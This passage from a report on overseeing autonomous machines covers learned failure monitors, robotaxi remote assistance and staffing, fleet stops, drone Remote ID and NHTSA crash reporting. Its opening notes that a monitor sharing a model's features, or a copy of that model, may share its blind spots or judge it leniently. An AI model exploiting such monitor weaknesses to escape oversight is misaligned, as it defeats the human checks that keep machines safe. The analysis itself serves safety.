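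A learned monitor can make the same errors as the model it monitors, even when the sensors work perfectly. SAFE and VLA-TuG read the internal features of the model they monitor, and FAIL-Detect uses image features that were trained together with the robot's own controller. If those features do not distinguish a glass door from an open doorway, neither the model nor the monitor can tell them apart. Even a separate vision-language model may have similar gaps, because VLA models usually start from pretrained vision-language models and the two may have learned from similar images. OpenAI's monitors raise the same concern, since they may be too lenient towards a copy of themselves.

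There are good reasons to accept some of this overlap. A model's internal features may contain signs of trouble that do not yet appear in its movements, and reading them takes almost no extra time. A completely separate system needs its own sensors and computing power, and it might be less accurate on new tasks. A detector that reads the model's features therefore seems useful as an early warning but a poor choice as the only protection against injury.

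At least one monitoring layer should use different sensors and much simpler software than the others. A force sensor in a robot's wrist works in glare, and a laser scanner can stop a cart in front of an obstacle that the camera software did not recognise. These sensors can also fail, for example when a scanner's beam passes through glass, but they are less likely to fail at the same moment as the camera.

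Engineers can check how independent two monitors are by counting how often both miss the same failure. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend keeping logs after release so that developers can study failures the monitors did not detect. Those logs should include random samples as well as the runs that set off an alarm.

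## Remote human supervision and stopping

When a machine's own monitors give an uncertain result, it can contact a remote human operator. In remote assistance, the operator answers a question or suggests a route, and the machine still controls its own movement. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes. A remote stop is a command to halt, and the machine usually determines where and how to stop.

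Most American robotaxi and driverless lorry companies say they use only remote assistance. Aurora told a senator that its staff can advise its driverless lorries but have no means of driving them (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla is an exception, because its staff may drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill or close to it and never faster than 10 mph, according to its letter to the same senator.

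Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

### From a question to the next movement

Motional's letter describes a typical request, in which one of its cars reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The car stops and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a plan for getting through. An agent studies the view from the exterior cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.

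Before moving, the car compares the agreed plan with what its sensors detect at that moment. If something has entered the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it. If the connection drops, the car finds or keeps a safe position and stops.

Waymo's cars can continue driving while they wait for a remote agent to answer a request. The company says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

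All seven companies that wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey rely on the car's final check to reject dangerous advice from remote assistants. That check has failed at least once. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The check should work well when bad advice would steer the car into an object it can detect. It is probably much weaker when the car requests help with something it could not interpret, because the car then has little information to check the answer against.

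### What delay does to remote driving

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and each command takes time to reach the car. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. If someone drove a car at 50 km/h over that connection, the car would travel 2.1 metres before the driver saw an obstacle and another 2.1 metres before the command to brake reached it. The driver's reaction time, perhaps one second, would add 13.9 metres.

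Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect may turn it further, and then has to steer back when both movements take effect. Markey's office cites research from 2019 suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A low speed limit reduces the risk. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph (16 km/h), a car covers 2.2 metres in half a second, compared with 6.9 metres at 50 km/h.

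The table combines the companies' letters with further answers they gave to Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
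| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Only the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk but acknowledges that no research or federal standard establishes what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and the car checks the agent's answer afterwards, but a shortage of agents can add minutes.

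### How many people supervise a fleet

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent the seven companies 14 questions on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of its remote staff work overseas. Waymo said in a letter on 17 February that about half of its remote staff were in the Philippines.

According to the letter, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same numbers. That works out at one agent for about 43 vehicles, although Waymo states no ratio and told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential. The actual workload differs from this ratio because some vehicles are parked or charging, and the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the emergency services. Each request goes to any free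 agent with the right certification, who then returns to the pool, so agents are not assigned a fixed set of vehicles.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on its rate of requests. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 agents worked nonstop, they could answer about one request for every 3 miles driven. The true rate is presumably much lower, but these figures are consistent with both one request every 30 miles and one every 3,000.

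Motional instead disclosed that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026. Its cars have probably become better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of requests could still have risen.

No federal standard covers the training, licensing or working hours of remote staff, and company practices vary widely. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months, and in 2025 it had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the programme. Its agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one, and only staff in the United States handle the most complex cases. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's staff work just under seven hours a day and take a 10-minute break for every 75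 minutes worked.

### When many cars need help at once

The average number of people busy answering a fleet's requests for help is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That makes 300 requests an hour, which occupy 2.5 people on average. If the requests arrive independently, a team of six could answer about 95% of them immediately.

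Now suppose each vehicle needs a minute of help every ten minutes. The fleet would make 18,000 requests an hour and would need 300 people to handle them. With only 70 on duty, the team could complete 70 requests a minute, so it would take about 43 minutes to help each of the 3,000 cars once. Each car would spend nine of those minutes driving, one getting help and about 33 stopped, waiting for help, so about 2,300 cars would be waiting at any moment.

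Something similar happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, during the power cut described earlier. Before crossing a junction where the traffic lights were out, Waymo's cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requests from the Bay Area cars alone may have been enough to cause the backlog. If 800 of those cars had each needed a minute of help every ten minutes, they would have kept 80 people busy at any one time, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

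*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's director of emergency management told a hearing that emergency services had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at the hearing, on 2 March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed its responses to both the cars and the hotline.

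Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This seems largely right, although Waymo had designed the cars to ask for confirmation. More staff would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared every street. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an agent cannot help a car without a connection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

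Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests when they would otherwise surge. It also removes a human check from junctions that are more dangerous than usual, so the change is an improvement only if the cars handle them well without that check.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It did not name any company or incident in the letter. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving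 Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites local media reports from late May that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

A firefighter can get a human driver to move with a look or a wave. A driverless car may recognise a hand signal, but if it does not, the firefighter has to phone the company or wait for its field staff. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) found both much slower than eye contact, gestures and conversation with a driver. Police can direct other traffic around a stalled car, and crews can try to move it, though KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they struggled to do so during the power cut. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. At the March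 hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

Tesla presents remote driving as a partial solution for badly placed cars, because its staff can move them without waiting for anyone to arrive. This may be a good use of remote driving, provided that the car still has a connection and someone responds promptly.

NHTSA's letter set no performance standard, but the agency promised to meet developers by the end of July and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers. On 30 July it announced a public docket for new guidance on automated driving, its first update since 2017. The topics include remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving* describes a one-year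 comment period, after which the agency will combine the draft chapters into a final document. Final guidance is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and it will not bind companies as a regulation would.

A bill from Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, would go further by requiring companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. Authorities could also issue a "geofence notice" that closes an area to driverless vehicles for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. The bill provides for civil penalties, but at the end of July it had only been introduced. The hotline rule would have made the 53-minute wait in San Francisco a violation. To comply with it during a citywide emergency, a company would probably need separate staff for the hotline and for assisting its cars.

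### Where a machine can safely stop

Driverless vehicles need a way to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, because the connection may have failed. Aurora's lorries can pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request for help. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to stop. Markey's office objects that these plans assume the vehicle can get off the road unaided. The objection is fair in the hardest cases, because the problem the vehicle can't handle may also prevent it from reaching the roadside.

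A drone can hover safely only while its battery lasts. Suppose a drone has enough charge for six minutes of flight and is 3 kilometres from its base, a five-minute trip at 10 metres per second. If it hovers while waiting for a human to answer, it must start back within one minute to reach the base. After that it has to land somewhere else, perhaps on a road or in water, so its software needs a list of landing sites and a deadline after which it stops waiting for a reply.

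A two-legged robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so it can fall if a remote operator cuts its power. If the centre of mass of a 60 kg robot drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly 100 times the energy of the robot arm moving at 1 metre per second in the earlier example. A safer stop command would make the robot put down what it is holding and kneel or sit before its motors switch off. That takes several seconds and does not work if the balance software has failed.

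### Halting a whole fleet

Stopping many machines at once can create new problems, as happened in the Wuhan outage. In San Francisco, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company said most trips in progress had finished first.

An orderly halt like this is safer for passengers and other traffic, but it takes time. If a city's depots could take in five cars a minute, 800 cars would need two hours and 40 minutes to return. That delay is acceptable if the danger comes from where the cars are, as in a power cut. If a fault affects their brakes or steering, every extra minute of driving adds to the risk, and it may be better to have them stop at the nearest kerb, even if that blocks some streets.

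Operators can often avoid a full halt by restricting one activity, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. This only works if they know which activity is dangerous, which they may not after a cyberattack or an unexplained series of crashes.

Machines that the manufacturer has sold are harder to halt. A stop command reaches only those that are connected, so a robot that has been offline for a month would keep working. Each robot could instead need fresh permission from a server every day, so that an offline robot would stop within 24 hours. But a server failure longer than a day would then disable every robot, including any that someone depends on for care. Permission should expire only when the robot is in a safe state, such as on its charger, and not halfway up a staircase.

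### Would more human supervision help?

People are good at making sense of scenes that a car has never encountered, and more remote operators would shorten the queues for help. They could also watch cars continuously instead of waiting for requests. This would address a serious weakness of remote assistance: a car requests help only if it detects a problem, so one that fails to recognise a closed lane can drive into it without alerting anyone.

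Continuous supervision would be expensive. At an assumed $25 an hour, keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock costs $294,000 a week, or about 74 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. Assigning one person to each of 3,000 vehicles would cost $12.6 million a week, or $31.50 a trip. Having each person watch ten cars would cost less, but they would be looking away from any given car most of the time.

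Even a person who watched a single car might not react quickly enough. With the network delay and reaction time assumed above, a command to brake would arrive 1.3 seconds after the danger appeared, but the pedestrian in the earlier example left only 0.8 seconds. Staying alert for hours is also hard when almost nothing happens, and a safer car makes this worse because its supervisor has less to do. Breaks and shorter shifts help with fatigue but do not make the work less monotonous.

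Extra staff would probably do more good as a reserve for emergencies than as full-time watchers. They could answer the first-responder hotline, clear groups of blocked cars and look for the same problem across many vehicles. Companies could cross-train employees from other departments, which would cost much less than employing a supervisor for every car. To check whether the reserve was large enough, regulators could require companies to disclose how often their vehicles need help and how long they wait for it, both on average and on the worst days.

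## Identifying machines and operators in public places

Online monitoring starts from an account, which the provider can trace or suspend, and the provider can also warn the account's holder. But a person who sees a machine in the street may not know whose it is. A robotaxi has a licence plate and usually its company's name on the side. Neither is visible on a drone 100 metres up, and the drone's pilot may be standing behind a building.

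American drones had to carry a registration number on the outside, but nobody could read it from the ground. In 2019, people reported an average of six unauthorised drone flights a day to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, according to *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), a federal appeals court opinion. Los Angeles International Airport documented 205 reports of nearby drones from April 2016 onwards and identified and contacted the operator in only one, according to Defense Daily. The FAA responded by adding Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone while it flies. Remote ID is much more developed than any comparable system for ground robots.

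### What a drone broadcasts

Since 16 March 2024, the FAA has required drones to broadcast identifying information if they weigh over 249 grams or fly under Part 107, its rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights. Lighter drones that people fly for fun are exempt. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) created the requirement, which is now in 14 CFR Part 89.

From take-off to shutdown, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts:

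- its serial number, or a session ID in its place;
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity;
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of its control station, which is usually where the pilot is standing;
- the time of the position measurement;
- any emergency, such as a low battery.

*DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) gives a rate of one message a second and a position tolerance of 100 feet (30 metres) in 95% of cases. A drone flying at 15 metres per second moves only 15 metres between messages, so an observer can use the signal to identify each of several well-separated drones.

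The signal goes out over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and anyone nearby can read it with a phone app. The drone pilot who challenged the rule in court put its range at about a mile, while ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, gives about 10 miles or less. If the broadcast fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. Pilots using a module must keep the drone in sight. A drone with no Remote ID may fly only in areas that the FAA has approved for this, such as a model aircraft club's field, and only within sight of its pilot.

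### From a serial number to a name

Suppose a drone hovers over someone's garden. A neighbour with the right app can read its serial number and see that the pilot is in a car park 150 metres away. The app does not show a name, because the FAA's register linking serial numbers to owners is not public. The neighbour can walk over to the car park or call the police.

Until recently, the police could do little more than the neighbour while the drone was in the air. They had to ask one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement liaison agents for the owner's details. A reply typically took 48 hours, according to DRONELIFE, while ASSURE found that flights typically last under 35 minutes. The tribal, state and local police agencies that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, contacted for *Drones* (2024) knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation.

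The FAA has since built a lookup tool called DiSCVR. An officer enters a Remote ID number or marks an area on a map, and the tool returns the registered owner's name, phone number and address, according to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*. In one case, campus police investigating a suspicious drone over a university used the tool to find the operator, called him at home and confirmed that he had permission for a mapping flight.

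DiSCVR doesn't receive signals from drones, so an officer looking up a drone needs a phone app or sensor to read its number. The register lists the drone's owner, who may have lent it to someone else. The FAA warns that a search with no results does not prove a violation, since some drones do not need to be registered.

Access is still uneven. State and local police apply through a sponsor at the Department of Homeland Security. GAO reports that the Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access. Homeland Security's own Remote ID app was due by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation for a plan and timeline as open. GAO closed a separate recommendation about helping police after the FAA demonstrated a lookup app at a conference in March 2026. The demonstration is evidence that training has begun, but it does not show how often police identify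 a pilot or how often identifying one resolves a case.

### How many drones comply

According to ASSURE, 50% of the drones registered under Part 107 and 31% of recreational registrations had Remote ID equipment on record in April 2025. Together, that is about 347,000 of 871,000 registrations, or 40%.

These figures are a poor measure of compliance. Some registered drones may be unused, and others may fly only in the approved areas. A drone recorded as having the equipment could also have a broken transmitter. The figures exclude unregistered drones, whose owners are probably the least likely to comply.

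Remote ID sensors cannot measure what share of drones broadcast, because they detect only the ones that do. A better test would use radar or cameras to find every drone over a site, then check how many were broadcasting. Vehicle telemetry that relies only on triggers has a similar gap, because it misses events that don't set off a trigger.

The exemption for light drones may cover many flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which weighs less than the limit, was the most commonly detected model in 2025, at 19% of detected drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. Many of these drones evidently broadcast anyway, but recreational owners don't have to.

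One purpose of Remote ID is to help the authorities separate ordinary pilots from those who may pose a risk, but it does this less well when many ordinary pilots don't comply. Suppose 1,000 drones fly over a city in a week, and one belongs to an attacker who has switched off its Remote ID signal. If half of the harmless drones also send no signal, a drone without one has about a 1 in 500 chance of being the attacker's. If only 2% send no signal, the chance is about 1 in 21. Remote ID cannot identify an attacker who switches it off, but it can shorten the list of suspects if nearly everyone else complies.

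An attacker can also send a false signal. US rules do not require drones to authenticate their messages (*TBRD*, 2025), so a receiver cannot be sure that a message came from the drone it describes. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) deals mainly with collisions, since a drone might manoeuvre to avoid another that isn't there. For the police, the greater danger may be that a copied serial number leads them to an innocent owner.

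### Local signals and central networks

The FAA originally proposed requiring drones to also send their identification over the internet to private companies, which would store it for the agency. It dropped this requirement after public opposition and technical objections.

Many drones sold in the European Union broadcast identifying data locally, much as American ones do. In airspace that a member state designates as "U-space", Regulation (EU) 2021/664 also requires a network identification service. Each drone's data goes to a service provider, which passes it to the authorities, air traffic services and other providers, and makes part of it available to the public.

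A network lets someone in a control room see drones far beyond the range of a phone. But it needs a working connection, and it collects many pilots' positions in one place, where a provider could store them. Anyone who wants such a record from local broadcasts has to install sensors.

The American approach may change as more drones fly beyond their operators' sight. The pilot of such a drone may be in another city, so the broadcast position of the control station would not help people near the drone find the person responsible. Companies told GAO that local broadcasts are also not enough to manage this traffic, which needs real-time data over a network.

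These flights have so far relied mainly on individual waivers and test programmes. One programme, BEYOND, logged more than 48,000 such flights in its first phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. On 3 December, the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the text it had received in July, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA told GAO in May that the final rule would provide a path to networked data.

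The proposal would also require the pilot of a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft landing at or leaving an airport. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal early in 2026.

### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot, and his shop, RaceDayQuads, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the Remote ID rule, in a case often called *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*. Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for real safety and security concerns, but argued that the rule let the government track pilots constantly without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and a court can treat long-term tracking as a search even if the person was in public.

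The court rejected the challenge on 29 July 2022. Because Brennan wanted the whole rule struck down, he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application, and the court held that people who fly drones in the open air generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy about where they and their drones are. Pillard, the judge who wrote the opinion, gave three reasons why the rule did not authorise the kind of surveillance that earlier cases had condemned:

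- The rule requires owners to install equipment. It does not direct the police to monitor the signals.
- Flights are short and the signals are local. An FAA survey found that recreational pilots flew about seven times a month, for 94 minutes in total. In one of the earlier cases, police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days.
- The signal does not contain a name, and the rule lets only the FAA match a serial number to its owner.

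The court did not decide whether particular uses of Remote ID would be lawful. Brennan said police might follow a pilot continuously or locate one in a private back garden, but he could not show that either had happened or was about to. A pilot who can show this may still sue. The court also did not need to decide whether an exception to the warrant requirement would apply.

Some of the facts behind the ruling have since changed. The court had understood that the FAA would have to change its privacy rules and invite public comment before allowing access to owners' details for purposes beyond aviation safety and security. Police can now get those details directly through DiSCVR, "for specified purposes" according to an FAA briefing quoted by Unmanned Airspace.

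The court also relied on the difficulty of collecting signals in bulk, and on the FAA's statement that it had no plans to collect or keep them. But a private company's fixed sensors collected the broadcasts for ASSURE's study. The researchers analysed about 4.9 million measurements of the distance between a drone and its operator. They also mapped some operators' positions by land use and found many flights in residential neighbourhoods. The court had said that a drone's location data does not reveal whether the operator is at home, but someone who combined months of such records with a map could often make a good guess.

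According to DroneXL (2026), a follow-on study used the same network of 166 sensors at 64 locations. Even if each sensor reached 10 miles in every direction without overlap, they would cover about 52,000 square miles, or 1.4% of the country. That is far from the tracking "everywhere, all the time" that Brennan feared. The network could still reveal a lot about a pilot who regularly flies near a sensor, and such a pilot would probably have a stronger case than Brennan did.

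Strangers may be a more immediate concern than the police. In the 2025 data, the pilot was within 185 metres of the drone in 58% of position records and within about 930 metres in 93%, so an angry neighbour who can see the drone can often reach its pilot in a few minutes. People need to identify a drone to complain about it, but a serial number and a time would be enough for that, and they would need the pilot's position only if they intended to go to the pilot.

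A session ID can make it harder to follow one drone across flights, but it doesn't hide the pilot's location. A safer design would encrypt the control station's position so that only authorised officers could read it, though they would need a way to decrypt it on the spot. Pilots of crewed aircraft would lose little, since they don't need to know where the operator is to avoid the drone. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that no regulation yet includes a standardised version of Remote ID that protects privacy.

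### Robots on the ground

Part 89 applies only to aircraft. In the United States, states and cities set most of the rules for identifying delivery robots, and they rely on permits and visible numbers. Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots, one of the first, requires each robot to have a unique number and a clearly visible way to identify its operator. San Francisco began requiring permits to test delivery robots on its pavements the same year, and a person had to stay within 30 feet of each robot.

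A visible number suits these robots fairly well. They move at about walking pace, so someone knocked over by one can usually photograph it. The number can be traced to a company without revealing a private person's location. It also helps with monitoring, because the company can use the number and the time to find the right log, even if the robot's software did not flag the collision as an event to save.

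Security robots and humanoids fit less easily into these rules. A security robot often patrols private land, where a pavement permit may not apply. Passers-by can ask the business that occupies the site about the robot, but a contractor may own it and hold its recordings. A humanoid normally has a serial number, but this is little help to a stranger unless someone keeps a register of owners. The maker may know only the first buyer, who may no longer own the robot.

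Drone registration offers one model for humanoids. China has required owners of drones above 250 grams to register under their real names since 2017. A register for humanoids that go out in public could work like the one for cars, with a visible number that only the police could use to look up the owner's name. The robot would not need to broadcast its owner's position, because a witness would be close enough to read the number. An owner could cover or remove the number, but a robot without one would be easy to notice and much easier to stop than a drone.

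## Reporting incidents and field performance to authorities

Most of what authorities know about automated vehicles comes from reports that the companies write themselves. NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. It has since eased the order's requirements but did not repeal it, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation early in 2025 that the new administration would.

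### Which crashes American companies must report

The order applies only to the 106 companies it currently names, which include carmakers, developers of driving software, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while an attentive human supervises.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report if the driving automation system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. The rule therefore covers crashes in which the software got into difficulty, handed control to the driver and was off by the moment of impact.

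A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, the braking may have contributed, and an allegation that it did is enough. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- Within five calendar days of learning of it, a company must report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needed towing also counts.
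- By the 15th of the following month, a company must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Cheaper damage counts if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

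The present version took effect on 16 June 2025. It dropped a one-day deadline for some reports, most duplicate reports of the same crash, and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. It also added the $1,000 threshold, which excludes many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA considers these crashes less likely to help its investigations. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore be due to the new rules rather than safer driving.

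The order is still in force in December 2026. NHTSA issued this version on 24 April 2025 for three years, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, keeps the order unchanged. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up from 19 November, mentions no later change.

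Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information like this, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. OMB last approved the collection in March 2023, for three years, and NHTSA was asking for a reinstatement in May 2026. A company might have a defence against enforcement for any period without a valid approval. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

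### Counts without miles

A company that reports fewer crashes may still have a higher crash rate. Suppose Company A reports 60 crashes in a year over 20 million miles, and Company B reports 12 over 2 million miles. A had three crashes per million miles and B had six. Even these rates are uncertain, since B's 12 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 10.5 per million miles. The rates may also reflect different driving conditions, for example if B's cars work in dense city traffic while A's drive mostly on freeways.

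The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive. In May, NHTSA refused to add a mileage requirement. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism never meant to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for a fault that a single crash can reveal, such as a car ignoring a red light. It works less well for a fault that makes an ordinary kind of crash somewhat more common, because nobody can tell whether 20 rear-end collisions are too many without knowing how far the cars drove.

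NHTSA's crash counts don't show whether automated driving systems are safer than Level 2 systems. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from automated driving systems and 3,704 from Level 2 systems, although NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that publishes the data, says Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles. Companies have to report minor damage for automated driving systems but not for Level 2 systems, and they are much more likely to hear about crashes involving automated driving systems.

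### Crashes the regulator never hears about

A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash from the car itself. Makers of cars with Level 2 driver assistance often rely on customers' reports. A customer may not mention that the system was on, and the car may not have recorded it. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one with little because it knows about more of them.

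A company must report what it knows and update its report if it learns more, but the order doesn't require it to look for further details. This gives companies an incentive to collect less data, since doing so could lower their reported crash counts. Tesla's telemetry missed some Autopilot crashes, as described earlier, but a competitor with no telemetry could have missed far more and looked better in the public data.

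Some of the reports NHTSA receives are difficult to use. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this. A company may also claim confidentiality for the version of its driving system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash.

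Those are probably the three most useful fields for an outsider trying to work out why a car crashed. The company has to justify its confidentiality claim and mark the exact words it wants to withhold from the account, and NHTSA can reject the request. The public version omits the material the company claims is confidential until the agency decides. State governments cannot get the confidential parts from NHTSA either.

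### The Cruise case

A company can also leave the worst part of an incident out of its report even when it knows exactly what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). This is the crash described earlier, in which the car's software misclassified the situation.

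By the morning after the crash, when Cruise began to brief officials, its employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. They played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the employees had relied on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

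California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked for the full video, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to submit a plan for better reporting. The penalty was about 1% of the maximum the order now allows for a related series of violations. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500. Losing the permits cost Cruise much more than these fines. It halted its driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though the crash was not GM's only reason.

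Cruise had the video and knew what it showed when it wrote its first report, so a shorter deadline would not have prevented the omission. Government agencies discovered the omission by comparing what they had heard. In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. NHTSA declined, partly because verification would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. It also said that it checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and investigates some crashes itself.

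The agency is right that the first report should not be delayed, but it could still require the raw footage a few days later whenever someone has been hurt. That would have exposed Cruise's omission, and it should take little extra work for a company that already stores the footage.

### Near misses and the burden on companies

The order covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report its school-bus or freeway problems. Waymo disclosed both in recall filings because manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report safety defects. That duty begins only once the company concludes that a defect exists, and by then its cars may have made the same mistake many times.

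California has also started to collect some of these events through notices of noncompliance. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to use these notices to tell the manufacturer about a traffic violation when there is no driver to ticket, according to Garcia (2026) in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*. An officer has to see the violation, so the notices probably cover only a small share of violations.

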